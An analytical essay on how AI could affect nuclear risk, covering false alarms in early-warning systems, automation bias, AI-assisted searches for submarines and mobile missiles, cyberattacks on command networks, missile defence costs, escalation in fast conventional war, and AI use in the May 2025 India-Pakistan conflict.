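The right-hand column of the table shows what a tenfold cut in false alarms would do. In calm times there would be one false alarm a decade instead of one a year. That would help, since each false alarm is a chance for someone to blunder. But the remaining alarms would be more believable, and in a crisis the officers would be nearly certain that an alarm was real with or without the cut.

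Some of the tools for reducing false alarms already exist. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. It uses machine learning to estimate from an object's speed, shape and altitude whether it is likely to be a missile. Other programs could compare a suspected launch with the infrared record of earlier ones, or detect when a sensor's readings resemble those of a broken sensor. Detecting broken sensors would be useful because many past false alarms came from faulty equipment, though the 1980 fault was in the message system, not a sensor.

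Austin Long, a former deputy director for strategic stability on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, makes the strongest case for going further, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). He points out that American warning is already highly automated, so AI should be compared with today's semi-automated system rather than one run entirely by careful humans. AI could combine satellite and radar data with records of past launches and intelligence on how ready an enemy's forces are. He considers the added risk of a false alarm "likely modest".

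*Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 32 experts from nuclear security and the technology industry, conducted for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington nonprofit. More reliable warning was among the potential benefits they mentioned most. The paper reports a range of opinions rather than a consensus, and does not count how many people held each one.

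AI might also save time. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, suggests that recognizing a launch faster could give leaders longer to think, making a hasty response to a false warning less likely. However, even instant analysis could add at most about five minutes to the president's ten, and radar would still be unable to detect a warhead until it rose above the radar's horizon. Participants in a workshop summarized in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) feared instead that quick analysis would encourage quick decisions. They also noted that governments can gain decision time without AI. For example, a government that does not plan to launch under attack has far more time to decide.

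### What could go wrong

Engineers would have to train the software on simulated attacks, and the 1979 alarm shows why this is a problem. The data on the screens that day came from a simulated attack, so a program trained on such simulations would probably have reported a real attack with great confidence. The error was discovered because other sensors, which were monitoring the real sky, detected nothing.

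Simulated data also makes the program's confidence hard to interpret. When a weather forecaster gives a 90 percent chance of rain, anyone can check whether it rains on nine out of ten such days. When a warning program reports a 90 percent chance of attack, there are no past attacks to check it against. Engineers can measure how often it gives false alarms, but they can only estimate how often it would miss a real attack.

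An enemy, or a third party that wanted a war between two others, might also try to deceive the program. Horowitz mentions hacking, false signals and tampering with the training data. One remedy Shaw and colleagues describe is to run several different models and let them vote. This works to the extent that the models' errors are unrelated. Three models trained on the same simulations may all make the same mistake, and their agreement would then reassure the officers without giving them new information.

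The same objection applies, less obviously, to Long's proposal to include intelligence about an enemy's readiness. Suppose the program raises its estimated probability of an attack because Russian submarines have left port. The president is already worried about the submarines, and will count them twice unless someone explains what went into the program's estimate. Bayes' rule requires the estimate before the alarm to be separate from the sensor evidence, which is hard to do when a program combines everything into one score.

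Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that small mistakes could grow as they pass from one connected system to the next. Some of the AI may be in ordinary intelligence tools outside nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), so that leaders do not know it has shaped the information they see. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026), he judges that this influence on what commanders believe may be more dangerous than giving AI authority over the weapons.

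### Whether people overrule the machine

Much of the case for AI in warning assumes that an officer will catch its mistakes, as Petrov did. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this assumption in another setting, in a 1999 experiment that Horowitz cites. They had students fly a simple flight simulator while watching a set of gauges. Some students had a usually reliable computer aid that pointed out events and recommended actions. When the aid missed an event, students using it noticed the event 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without an aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed the recommendation about 65 percent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it and they knew the gauges were always correct.

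Results from students may not apply to military officers, but professionals make these errors too. In a 1998 simulator study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found the same errors among airline pilots. Pilots who felt personally accountable for their performance checked the automation more often and made fewer mistakes. In the 2003 Iraq war, crews of Patriot air defence batteries shot down friendly aircraft after the system misidentified them.

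In a larger experiment, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, in some cases with advice from an AI or a human analyst. People with almost no experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little trusted it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. A short training course could therefore do harm if it teaches officers only a little about AI but leaves them very confident.

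None of these experiments put anyone in charge of a nuclear warning. An officer in that position might be far more cautious, or far more afraid of ignoring a real attack. The officers of 1980 did well, perhaps because they dealt with odd readings several times a day and knew that the system made mistakes. A program that removed nearly all the false alarms would also remove that practice, and officers would face their first serious error after years in which the machine had always been right.

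### Too much trust, then too little

Horowitz, who worked on new technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, argues that optimists and pessimists about AI may both be right, at different times. At first, people expect more of a technology than it can do. He calls this the automation bias period and considers it the most dangerous for nuclear stability, because militaries might hand warning tasks to programs that are not ready. Accidents and disappointments then create a trust gap, in which people expect less of the technology than it can do. Union generals in the American Civil War, for example, kept their soldiers on muzzle-loading rifles although better breech-loaders were available. The equivalent mistake in early warning would be to refuse a program that could have exposed a false alarm. With experience, people's expectations eventually match the technology's performance, a stage he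 calls calibration.

He admits the scheme is only a model. Some technologies, such as DVD players, never had a period of hype, and there is hardly any evidence yet on AI in nuclear forces. He also thinks a small trust gap might be useful in attack warning because it would guard against automation bias.

The last stage is the least plausible for early warning. People learn how far to trust a tool by seeing when it is right and when it is wrong. Warning officers would see many quiet days and some false alarms, but if deterrence holds, they will never see the program detect a real attack. They could learn how far to trust the program when it raises no alarm, but they would learn very little about how far to trust it in a real attack.

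### From warning to advice

The same problems arise when the information reaches the president. American presidents have a binder of reference material for nuclear decisions, known as the Black Book. Long describes a series of small changes to it. An aide could put the same pages on a tablet, then add links to databases. The tablet could next show information the president seemed to want but had not asked for, and finally recommend courses of action with their pros and cons. Each step looks reasonable after the one before, but Long thinks each probably adds risk.

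The way a system presents information could affect how people interpret it. The Federation of American Scientists gives the example of a satellite image that might be described by either a green box reading "missile fueling identified" or a flashing red one reading "missile launch preparation detected". One expert told Shaw and colleagues that a polished briefing from a language model could lead a president to assume that staff had already thought hard about its contents. Researchers have separately used simulated crises to study whether such models give rash advice.

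### What the great powers are doing

The United States already uses rule-based software to combine warning data from several command centres, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and its military has used narrow AI tools on warning and signals intelligence for years. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find links analysts might miss, Agahi reports. The head of Strategic Command told senators in March 2025 that it would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", under human authority. It is not publicly known whether American nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems use generative AI, though much of the equipment is too old to run it.

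Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3. This seems to contradict the Federation's account, but much of the difference probably comes from how AI and NC3 are defined. Some people call software that follows written rules AI, while others consider it ordinary computing, and a program that sorts satellite data may or may not count as part of NC3.

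Far less is known about China. Its military writes enthusiastically about "intelligent" warfare, but the experts at the Federation's workshop had little public information about its plans for nuclear warning. Their views on how willing Chinese leaders are to trust AI were largely conjecture. For Russia, the public evidence is mostly about automatic retaliation and uncrewed nuclear weapons, not machine learning in its satellites and radars.

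Governments may act on such guesses anyway. The workshop's participants observed that the United States and China each assume the other is bringing AI into its nuclear forces, and that a state might wrongly believe its rival had connected its warning system directly to its missiles. A government that believed this would have to worry about its rival's false alarms as well as its own.

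## Whether AI could make a disarming first strike possible

A government may detect an attack in good time and still be unable to answer it, if the attack destroys its weapons or cuts it off from them. The argument that AI could bring this about has four steps:

1. Deterrence works only if enough of a state's weapons would survive an attack to do unacceptable damage in return.
2. Weapons survive because the attacker cannot find them, cannot break through their protection or cannot hit them all.
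3. AI could help an attacker find the hidden weapons, destroy the protected ones, block the order to retaliate, or shoot down the missiles that are left.
4. A state with that ability could attack a nuclear rival, or threaten to, without much fear.

Few people dispute the first two steps. The third is a technical question with a different answer for each kind of weapon. The fourth does not follow automatically, because a leader would have to risk the country on a plan that nobody could rehearse.

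Nuclear deterrence will probably survive advances in AI, according to Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and security at the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, who spoke on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large lead in AI could undo deterrence by the mid-2030s.

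### Submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for submarines, but sound bends and scatters in the ocean. Engineers have also made the boats very quiet. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, notes that nuclear submarines have such trouble detecting one another that they occasionally collide.

AI might help find submarines by combining clues that are too faint to mean much separately. A steel hull slightly disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and a moving submarine can leave a wake on the surface that a radar satellite may detect in some conditions. A program could compare these traces with sonar recordings and intercepted signals, then send underwater drones to follow whatever it found.

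Even very good detection might not be enough for a disarming first strike. Suppose a rival has 12 submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding all 12 is 0.95^12, or about 54 percent. The chance that exactly one escapes is 34 percent, and the chance that two or more do is 12 percent. One surviving submarine would be more than enough to retaliate. *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (Lamb and Grego, 2026) puts the load of a single Russian submarine at 16 missiles with about 100 warheads. To have a 95 percent chance of finding the whole fleet, the attacker would need a 99.6 percent chance of finding each submarine.

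This calculation fails if one discovery exposes every submarine at once. Boats of the same class have similar hulls, engines and propellers, so a method that finds one may find them all. A new sensor might have a 95 percent chance of working, and reveal the entire fleet if it works and nothing if it doesn't. The attacker would still have a 95 percent chance of finding any given submarine, but the chance of finding all 12 would also be 95 percent. In the other 5 percent of cases, all 12 would survive. An attacker could reduce that risk by testing the sensor in peacetime, but could not find out whether the defender was saving a countermeasure for war.

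Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond. The sensors used to hunt submarines can also protect them, and a navy can install and maintain them more easily near its own coast than near an enemy's. Russia and China already keep their missile submarines in nearby seas, where their ships, aircraft and mines threaten any American submarine sent to find them. The United States had 96 attack submarines in 1985 but only 50 in 2022, and in a war it would need them for many other jobs. The defender can also mislead the hunters, for instance by playing recorded submarine noise through an underwater loudspeaker.

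Pimpale is more confident in satellites. A large constellation of radar satellites could look for submarine wakes day and night, and satellites with lasers could detect even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres in clear weather. That depth seems optimistic, since seawater absorbs light quickly. The satellites would also provide only occasional sightings, and Pimpale agrees that an attacker would need underwater drones to track the submarines between sightings. Winter-Levy doubts that drones could do this, because they have short endurance and cannot communicate far without revealing themselves. Covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of them.

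The United States once had a temporary lead in tracking submarines. From the 1960s to the 1980s, its navy could often follow Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Even so, the lead never gave the United States a way to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal.

Small submarine fleets are more exposed to a disarming strike. The Australian Naval Institute's *US sea-based nuclear deterrent in a new era* calls submarines the most survivable part of the American arsenal but also the most brittle, because an enemy that sinks one boat or cuts its communications puts all its missiles out of use at once. Britain's only nuclear weapons are on submarines, and it normally keeps one submarine on patrol. With only one at sea, an enemy with a 95 percent chance of finding each submarine would have the same chance of finding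 Britain's entire force at sea.

### Mobile missiles

Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, which they hide in tunnels or under netting and move between sites at night or under cloud. Winter-Levy thinks AI is well suited to searching for them. The United States probably has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. Engineers also have plenty of pictures for training a program to recognize the launchers, because China parades its own through Beijing.

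To destroy a mobile launcher, the attacker needs to know where it is now, and sightings go out of date quickly. A launcher that drives at 60 kilometres an hour and goes unseen for 30 minutes could be anywhere within 30 kilometres of its last known position, a circle of about 2,800 square kilometres. If a warhead destroys any launcher within 3 kilometres, the attacker needs at least 100 warheads to cover the circle. If the launcher has to stay on a single road, it must be somewhere along a 60-kilometre stretch, and ten warheads would be enough. For a real road network, the number falls somewhere in between.

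The area the truck could be in grows with the square of the time since it was last seen, so more frequent sightings help the attacker a great deal. After five minutes the circle covers only about 80 square kilometres. But the truck can keep moving while the attacker's missile is in the air. Even if an intercontinental missile is fired at the moment of a perfect sighting, the truck has 30 minutes to move, unless later sightings can correct the warhead's aim. Pimpale suggests that submarines could fire missiles on low, fast paths that cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. That would shrink the circle to about 310 square kilometres.

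Radar satellites can see at night and through cloud, which removes much of the launchers' traditional cover. But according to Winter-Levy and Lalwani, the defender has cheap countermeasures. It can hang netting over more roads, drive its launchers faster, build decoy trucks and, in a crisis, attack the satellites. Nine convincing decoys for every launcher would give the attacker ten times as many targets.

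Militaries already use AI to choose targets on a large scale. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the war on Iran, using AI tools to combine intelligence and help set priorities. This is weak evidence that AI could make a disarming strike possible, because an air force that misses a target in a conventional war can try again the next day.

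### Silos

Everyone knows where the silos are, so AI can add little to the search. What matters is whether a warhead lands close enough to break one open. A standard formula gives the chance as

P = 1 − 0.5^((R/C)²),

where R is the distance within which the warhead destroys the silo and C is the radius within which half of all such warheads land. If R and C are equal, the chance is 50 percent. If engineers halve C, it rises to 94 percent. Modern missiles are much more accurate than those of the Cold War, as the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press showed in a 2017 study that Pimpale cites. The worry about disarming strikes is accordingly older than modern AI: American University notes that two leading scholars warned in 2006 that the age of mutually assured destruction was ending.

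Destroying nearly all of America's 400 missile silos would still take many warheads. If each warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying its silo, and failures are independent, two warheads have a 96 percent chance. Firing 800 warheads, two at each silo, would then leave about 16 missiles, and firing a third at each would leave about three.

The defender could also launch its missiles under attack, so the incoming warheads would hit empty silos. Pimpale points out that silo missiles react faster than other nuclear forces and that their communications are the hardest to disrupt. An attacker would therefore have to confuse the defender's warning system or strike before the defender could decide to launch.

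Pimpale adds that very accurate missiles could carry small warheads that produce little fallout. A disarming strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which could weaken a leader's moral reluctance to order one. But small warheads work only if the attacker knows the exact positions of its targets. An attacker that had to bomb large areas of countryside to destroy mobile missile launchers would kill far more people.

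### Cyberattacks on command networks

Instead of disabling the weapons, an attacker could block the order to fire them. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) points out that the weapons are poor targets for hackers because they are simple and not connected to a network. The systems that carry launch orders may be easier to attack. Lalwani counts more than 150 separate systems in American nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and the Modern War Institute at West Point counts about 250.

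Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten a country's ability to strike back, and also the hardest to assess. Pimpale thinks an outright takeover of a warning system is unlikely. But he notes that Anthropic's AI model Mythos has shown how well AI can find software flaws, and such flaws might let an attacker confuse or delay the warning. Even a short delay could matter if it gave the attacker time to find and hit the remaining trucks and submarines.

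The attacker would probably need to break in well before the war and stay inside undetected. A defender that discovered the intrusion could repair the flaw and might conclude that a first strike was coming. Because testing malware on the real network could expose the intrusion, the attacker would have to test it on a model of a system whose design is secret. AI can also help the defender find the same flaws first, and nobody knows which side will gain more.

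A successful attack on the command network might still not prevent retaliation. Some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may contain an order to fire. The commander opens it after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Perimeter system was also meant to make retaliation possible after such an attack.

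### Missile defence and Golden Dome

Even a modest missile defence might stop the few missiles that survived a first strike, and a perfect one would remove the need to find the enemy's missiles beforehand. The United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defence over about seven decades, but Lamb and Grego conclude that no system has yet been shown to be capable of intercepting even one missile or warhead in the conditions of a real nuclear attack.

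Golden Dome is President Trump's plan for a missile shield with interceptors on land, at sea and in space. His order of January 2025 covered attacks by any adversary, including Russia and China. Its managers have since said it will focus first on a strike against American leaders or an attack by a new missile power such as North Korea. Trump said in May 2025 that it would cost $175 billion and take three years. A year later the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026). The administration had released so few details that the CBO had to price its own illustrative design, as AP's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) explains. Even at that price, the shield would probably fail against an all-out attack, according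 to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Golden Dome Shield to Cost $1.2 Trillion, Watchdog Says* (2026).

More than 60 percent of the money would go to 7,800 interceptors in orbit, which could engage only ten targets at once, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. So many are needed because an interceptor has to reach a missile in the few minutes while its engines are burning, and nearly all the interceptors circling the Earth are too far away at any given moment. For each extra missile an enemy fires at the same time, the United States would need roughly 780 more interceptors, costing about $70 billion. Missiles with fast-burning solid fuel may require even more. Wilkins (2026), in *There’s Not Enough Money in the World for Trump’s Golden Dome*, cites an American Physical Society estimate of at least 1,600 interceptors for each one.

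Pimpale's case for missile defence rests on the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to cancel out each dollar the other spends on weapons. If stopping a $1 million missile takes a $10 million interceptor, the attacker has the cost advantage, but the defender would gain it if AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000. By the CBO's figures, even a tenfold saving would only reduce the cost of stopping one more missile from $70 billion to $7 billion, which is far more than any country pays for a missile.

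After its engines stop, a missile releases its warheads, which coast through space for most of the flight. A light decoy follows the same path as a heavy warhead because there is no air to slow the decoy. Machine learning could help tell them apart, but a model would have to be trained on observations of Russian and Chinese missile tests, and those countries can stage tests to mislead it. They could also avoid missile defenses. Russia, for example, is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean by itself.

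The defence looks more useful against the few missiles that might survive a first strike. If an attack left a rival with only ten, the CBO's interceptors could engage them all at once. This gives Russia and China a reason to worry about the defence even though it could never stop their full arsenals. But some of the ten missiles might still get through, and a single surviving Russian submarine could fire 16.

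### Whether AI helps the hider more

In 1996 the head of the US Air Force predicted that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to find, track and target anything that moved on the Earth's surface. That period has ended, and it is still not possible. RAND researcher Edward Geist argues in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* that better computers will not make it possible. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025) explains Geist's two reasons.

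One obstacle to using AI for a disarming first strike is that the data may be wrong, and the enemy has every reason to falsify it. To use unreliable data, an analyst needs a theory of which parts to ignore. The analyst can't get that theory from more data, because the new data may be unreliable too.

Geist's other reason comes from computational complexity, the study of how the work a problem requires grows with its size. Suppose sensors detect 30 objects, each either a launcher or a decoy. There are 2^30 possible combinations, or about a billion, and each additional object doubles that number. New data rules out some combinations but also gives the program more to check. In the worst case, the calculation could take far longer than a war would last.

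The argument about bad data seems stronger than the one about complexity to anyone planning an actual attack. Lin notes that the complexity results apply to the worst cases, and that typical cases or approximate answers may be much easier. Mathematicians have not proved that fast methods are impossible. An attacker with enough warheads could also strike all 30 objects without solving the puzzle.

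AI may help the defender produce bad data to mislead the attacker. Karadeniz (2025), in *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, describes the "fog-of-war machines" Geist imagines as systems that combine deepfakes, false signals and radar deception. The Modern War Institute suggests using underwater drones that adjust their noise to imitate missile submarines. An attacker who had learned to detect 12 submarines might then detect what seem to be 50. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report (Burdette, 2026), likewise advises the American military to use AI for deception and for fielding large numbers of weapons.

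The hider also knows its own forces best and can test decoys and other tricks against its own sensors before a war, while the seeker has to guess. But the hider does not know which features the enemy's software has learned to recognize. The way a decoy truck drives might still reveal it, even if its shape and heat are right.

### How large a lead an attacker would need

Much of the disagreement between Pimpale and Winter-Levy is about speed. Both accept that if the leading state turns new AI into usable military advantage faster than its rival can adapt, the rival will be vulnerable at times. Pimpale expects an AI leader to build satellites, drones and interceptors so cheaply that a poorer rival could see the danger and still be unable to afford a response. Winter-Levy replies that many responses are cheap and need no advanced AI.

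Pimpale's estimate that AI could cut costs tenfold is open to question. He supports it with the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development make up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, administration and sales make up 21 to 22 percent, and the direct cost of what they sell makes up the remaining 31 to 51 percent. If AI did all the research, development, administration and sales work for free, total costs would fall by only half to two-thirds. A tenfold reduction would also require direct costs to fall by two-thirds to four-fifths. Pimpale argues that they could, because parts such as the sensors satellites use to find their orientation can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware. Military products also require extra paperwork that AI could handle. A tenfold saving is therefore conceivable, but it depends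 on cheaper manufacturing and testing as well as cheaper engineering.

Rivals would notice thousands of new satellites and start to adapt before the project was finished, but they might not notice if better software suddenly allowed the United States to find launchers in pictures it already had. Winter-Levy considers this kind of lead more dangerous because the other side would not know it needed to respond. He also expects governments to be slow to rely on such software, because they would have to test it, rewrite their war plans and train people to use it. Meanwhile, rivals would keep changing how they operated their trucks and submarines.

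An attacker would also need everything to work on the same day. If it had an independent 90 percent chance of success against each of four kinds of target (submarines, trucks, silos and command networks), its chance of succeeding against all four would be about 66 percent. Lalwani doubts that a president would trust an AI system to have located every Chinese weapon, let alone start a nuclear war on that basis. The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1949, though it had few bombs at first and could not have counted on a quick victory.

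But some strategists think an imperfect first strike could be worthwhile. Russia has about 1,800 deployed warheads. Destroying 90 percent of them would leave 180, and destroying 99 percent would leave 18. Most academic theorists think retaliation with either number would be catastrophic and that the difference is unimportant for deterrence. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been American policy, see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. They also think that being able to limit the damage makes American threats more believable. If leaders accept that view, AI could change their decisions well before it made a disarming strike reliable. Technical studies cannot determine how much damage a future president would accept.

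### Why the fear matters even if it is wrong

A government that believes it could lose its ability to retaliate will act on that belief even if it is wrong. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) reported that some Chinese strategists feared the United States might be able to destroy all of China's nuclear forces in a first strike. Shanahan warns that AI able to locate submerged missile submarines reliably could erode a state's confidence that it can retaliate. Rivals would struggle to reassure that state, because denying that they can track its submarines proves nothing, and no navy will reveal how well it can track them.

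The fear also changes how leaders interpret an alarm. If they believe the enemy can disarm them, they may raise their estimate of the chance of an attack in a given hour from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. With the warning system from the earlier example, they would then judge an alarm 99 percent likely to be real instead of 50 percent, even though neither the sensors nor the enemy's plans have changed.

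Some responses to the fear of a disarming strike are much more dangerous than others. Building decoys, hardening communications or sending more submarines to sea costs money but does not shorten the time leaders have to decide. Building a larger arsenal encourages the rival to build more weapons too, and a policy of launching under attack makes any false alarm more dangerous. Winter-Levy adds that missile trucks have more accidents when they drive faster, and that submarines are harder to control when they stay off the radio to avoid detection. Governments might also give more officers the authority to fire, or attack the rival's AI projects before the rival's lead grows too large.

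Uncertainty about who is ahead can also restrain an attacker. The Modern War Institute expects it to encourage arms racing and more aggressive spying, but also to make a first strike less attractive, because the attacker could not be sure of success. This restraint works only if both sides are unsure. The danger arises when a defender overestimates the enemy's AI and the attacker trusts its own AI too much, and the same exaggerated claims could cause both errors. Lalwani therefore advises governments to be careful when they talk about a race for a "wonder weapon", and to search their nuclear systems for flaws that AI could exploit.

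A state could also start to lose its second-strike forces in a conventional war without anyone having planned it. Stefanick notes that American operations against China's attack submarines could threaten its missile submarines, which sail in the same waters. Chinese commanders who lost contact with a missile submarine would have to decide whether this was an accident of the conventional war or the start of a disarming strike.

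## Faster conventional war and automatic retaliation

A commander who loses contact with a missile submarine during a conventional war has to guess why, often with little time to find out. Machines that choose targets and return fire could make these losses of contact more common and leave commanders less time to work out the cause. This could lead to inadvertent escalation, in which deliberate attacks cause a war that neither side intended. Governments might also delegate the nuclear decision itself by building a system that would retaliate, or pass on the order to retaliate, without waiting for them.

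### Small wars under a stable nuclear balance

Nuclear weapons may make large wars less likely and small ones more likely. The British military writer B. H. Liddell Hart suggested this about the hydrogen bomb in 1954, and the political scientist Glenn Snyder later developed the idea into what scholars call the stability-instability paradox. When two rivals know that neither can disarm the other, each expects the other to avoid all-out war and so feels freer to start a limited fight. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistan sent troops into the Kargil district of Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping its arsenal would make India accept the result. India fought back and Pakistan withdrew. Yusuf and Zeb (2026), in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, count six militarized crises between the two countries since the 1998 tests.

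In *Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare*, Johnson (2024) describes two readings of the paradox. On the "red-line" reading, leaders start small fights because they trust that neither side will let one become nuclear. On the "brinkmanship" reading, they start them because the real risk of nuclear escalation, which both sides share, puts pressure on the rival to give way. Johnson favours the brinkmanship reading and argues that AI-enabled weapons, by making war faster and more complex, leave leaders with less control than they think. He supports this with two fictional wars over Taiwan, which illustrate how escalation could happen but, as he acknowledges, do not predict it.

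AI may also increase the number of fights, because a government may send a drone where it would not risk a pilot. Each extra clash between nuclear powers adds to the risk that nuclear weapons will be used.

### Entanglement and machine speed

Entanglement is the mixing of nuclear and conventional forces, sensors or networks, so that an attack on one threatens the other. Some missiles and aircraft can carry either kind of weapon, and a state that sees one coming cannot tell which kind it is carrying. A satellite may both watch for nuclear attack and guide conventional strikes. A nuclear headquarters may be next to a conventional air base.

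Targeting software could make these mix-ups more likely. South Asian Voices, an online magazine on South Asian security, points out that rocket and missile launchers can look alike to a sensor, so software working from bad data might direct a strike at a nuclear-capable launcher by mistake. The state that lost the launcher would have no way of knowing that the strike was an error and might conclude that someone had begun to destroy its nuclear forces.

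Speed would leave less time to correct such a misunderstanding. Horowitz notes that militaries want AI partly to act at "machine speed", before an opponent has decided what to do. A government that fears losing a conventional war in hours may plan to launch on warning. It may also authorize lower-ranking officers to fire if they lose contact with their leaders, a practice known as pre-delegation. These measures make a false alarm or a broken radio link more dangerous. But Horowitz also notes that nuclear war plans already allow for conventional defeat, so a quick defeat would not necessarily catch leaders unprepared.

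If two automated systems each responded to the other's last move within five seconds, they could make 120 moves between them in the ten minutes a president might have to think. But most weapons have to travel to their targets. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour needs more than an hour to cover 200 kilometres, however quickly a computer launches it. Escalation at machine speed is therefore most plausible in jamming, cyberattacks and close-range air defence, where an action takes effect almost at once.

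The research organisation RAND explored this in an early wargame that it reported in 2020. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Yuna Wong, who led the study, describes a future in which China dominated its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and everyone had autonomous weapons. Players set their systems to different levels of autonomy to show resolve. The designers had wondered whether robots might destroy only one another while nobody much cared, but Wong recalls that "it was a different game" once the fighting had killed people.

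RAND reported that the speed of the autonomous systems caused inadvertent escalation in the game. It also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially an enemy's attempts to de-escalate. This was a single exploratory game, played before today's AI systems existed, and its designers had to imagine how future weapons would behave. It shows that experienced people could escalate without meaning to, but not how likely that is.

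*Algorithmic Stability*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a simulated crisis between two fictional nuclear powers. CSIS ran the simulation in early 2023 with 29 people who had at least ten years' experience in national security, randomly divided into two groups. One group received an intelligence estimate of how far the rival had adopted AI, and the other was told that this was unknown. In the opening round, the groups' choices did not differ significantly. More than 60 percent of the players in each group combined several kinds of response, such as diplomacy and economic pressure, and nobody relied on military force alone.

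CSIS takes this as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory, but the result is too weak to support that conclusion. Each group had roughly 15 people, so a statistical test would probably miss a difference even if 30 percent of one group and 60 percent of the other chose an option. The game also varied what players knew about the rival's AI, not how fast machines acted. And CSIS itself concludes that ignorance of a rival's algorithms makes escalation more likely once fighting has begun. In a later round, conventional strikes hit the players' own early-warning radars and intelligence satellites. CSIS warns that a state attacking its rival's networks must avoid blinding the rival, since a blinded government may think a nuclear attack has begun.

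### India and Pakistan in May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 tourists at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, and on 7 May it struck nine sites there that it linked to terrorism. The four days of fighting that followed were the most serious between the two countries in decades, according to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), an early and openly tentative reconstruction. For the first time in their rivalry, both sides attacked each other with drones, India fired cruise missiles, and Pakistan fired conventionally armed ballistic missiles. Fewer than 200 people appear to have died, many of them from artillery and small-arms fire in Kashmir.

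Each government tried to limit the violence, but they disagreed about what counted as a limited response. India avoided military targets in its opening strikes, and Pakistan shot down Indian aircraft, probably several. The exchange could have ended there. The following night, according to India, Pakistan sent drones and missiles against 15 places. India struck air defence radars the next morning and called this a response "in the same domain, with the same intensity". But Pakistan had publicly denied attacking, so to Pakistanis the Indian response looked like new aggression. Even those who believed India's account could see strikes on Karachi and Lahore, their two largest cities, as out of proportion to a raid on much smaller Indian cities.

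Entanglement became more important as the targets changed. On 10 May India hit several air bases, including Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, a short distance from the headquarters of Pakistan's nuclear forces, according to NBR's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict*. India fired some BrahMos cruise missiles that day. Pakistan believes the BrahMos can carry a nuclear warhead, BusinessWorld reports, while India says it carries a conventional one. The governments also disagree about who started the last round of attacks. India says Pakistan attacked 26 places early that morning, and Pakistan says it did so only after India had bombed its bases.

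American officials worried about how Pakistan would interpret the strike on Nur Khan, according to South Asian Voices (2025). RUSI's *What can be learned from the latest conflict between India and Pakistan?* (2025) suggests that the pace of the strikes, and their closeness to nuclear command sites, may have persuaded outside powers that the conflict had gone too far. However, the Stimson Center notes that Washington became alarmed before the heaviest strikes. Vice President JD Vance called Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi on the evening of 9 May, Indian time, after receiving worrying intelligence. The intelligence might have concerned preparations to fire ballistic missiles or a change in Pakistan's nuclear readiness, but nobody has said publicly.

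India used AI in the fighting. In ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India’s first AI-enabled operation*, an Indian general says that the army combined 23 applications to build a picture of the battlefield and assess its strikes. One model used 26 years of data on Pakistani movements to predict where a gun or missile unit would be. The general claims that it was 94 percent accurate, without defining accuracy, and that a human stayed "in the loop". If he means that 94 of every 100 predicted positions were right, the other six could have led to strikes on the wrong targets unless someone caught the errors. India also reportedly used Israeli Harpy drones, which home in on radar signals without an operator, but their design predates modern machine learning.

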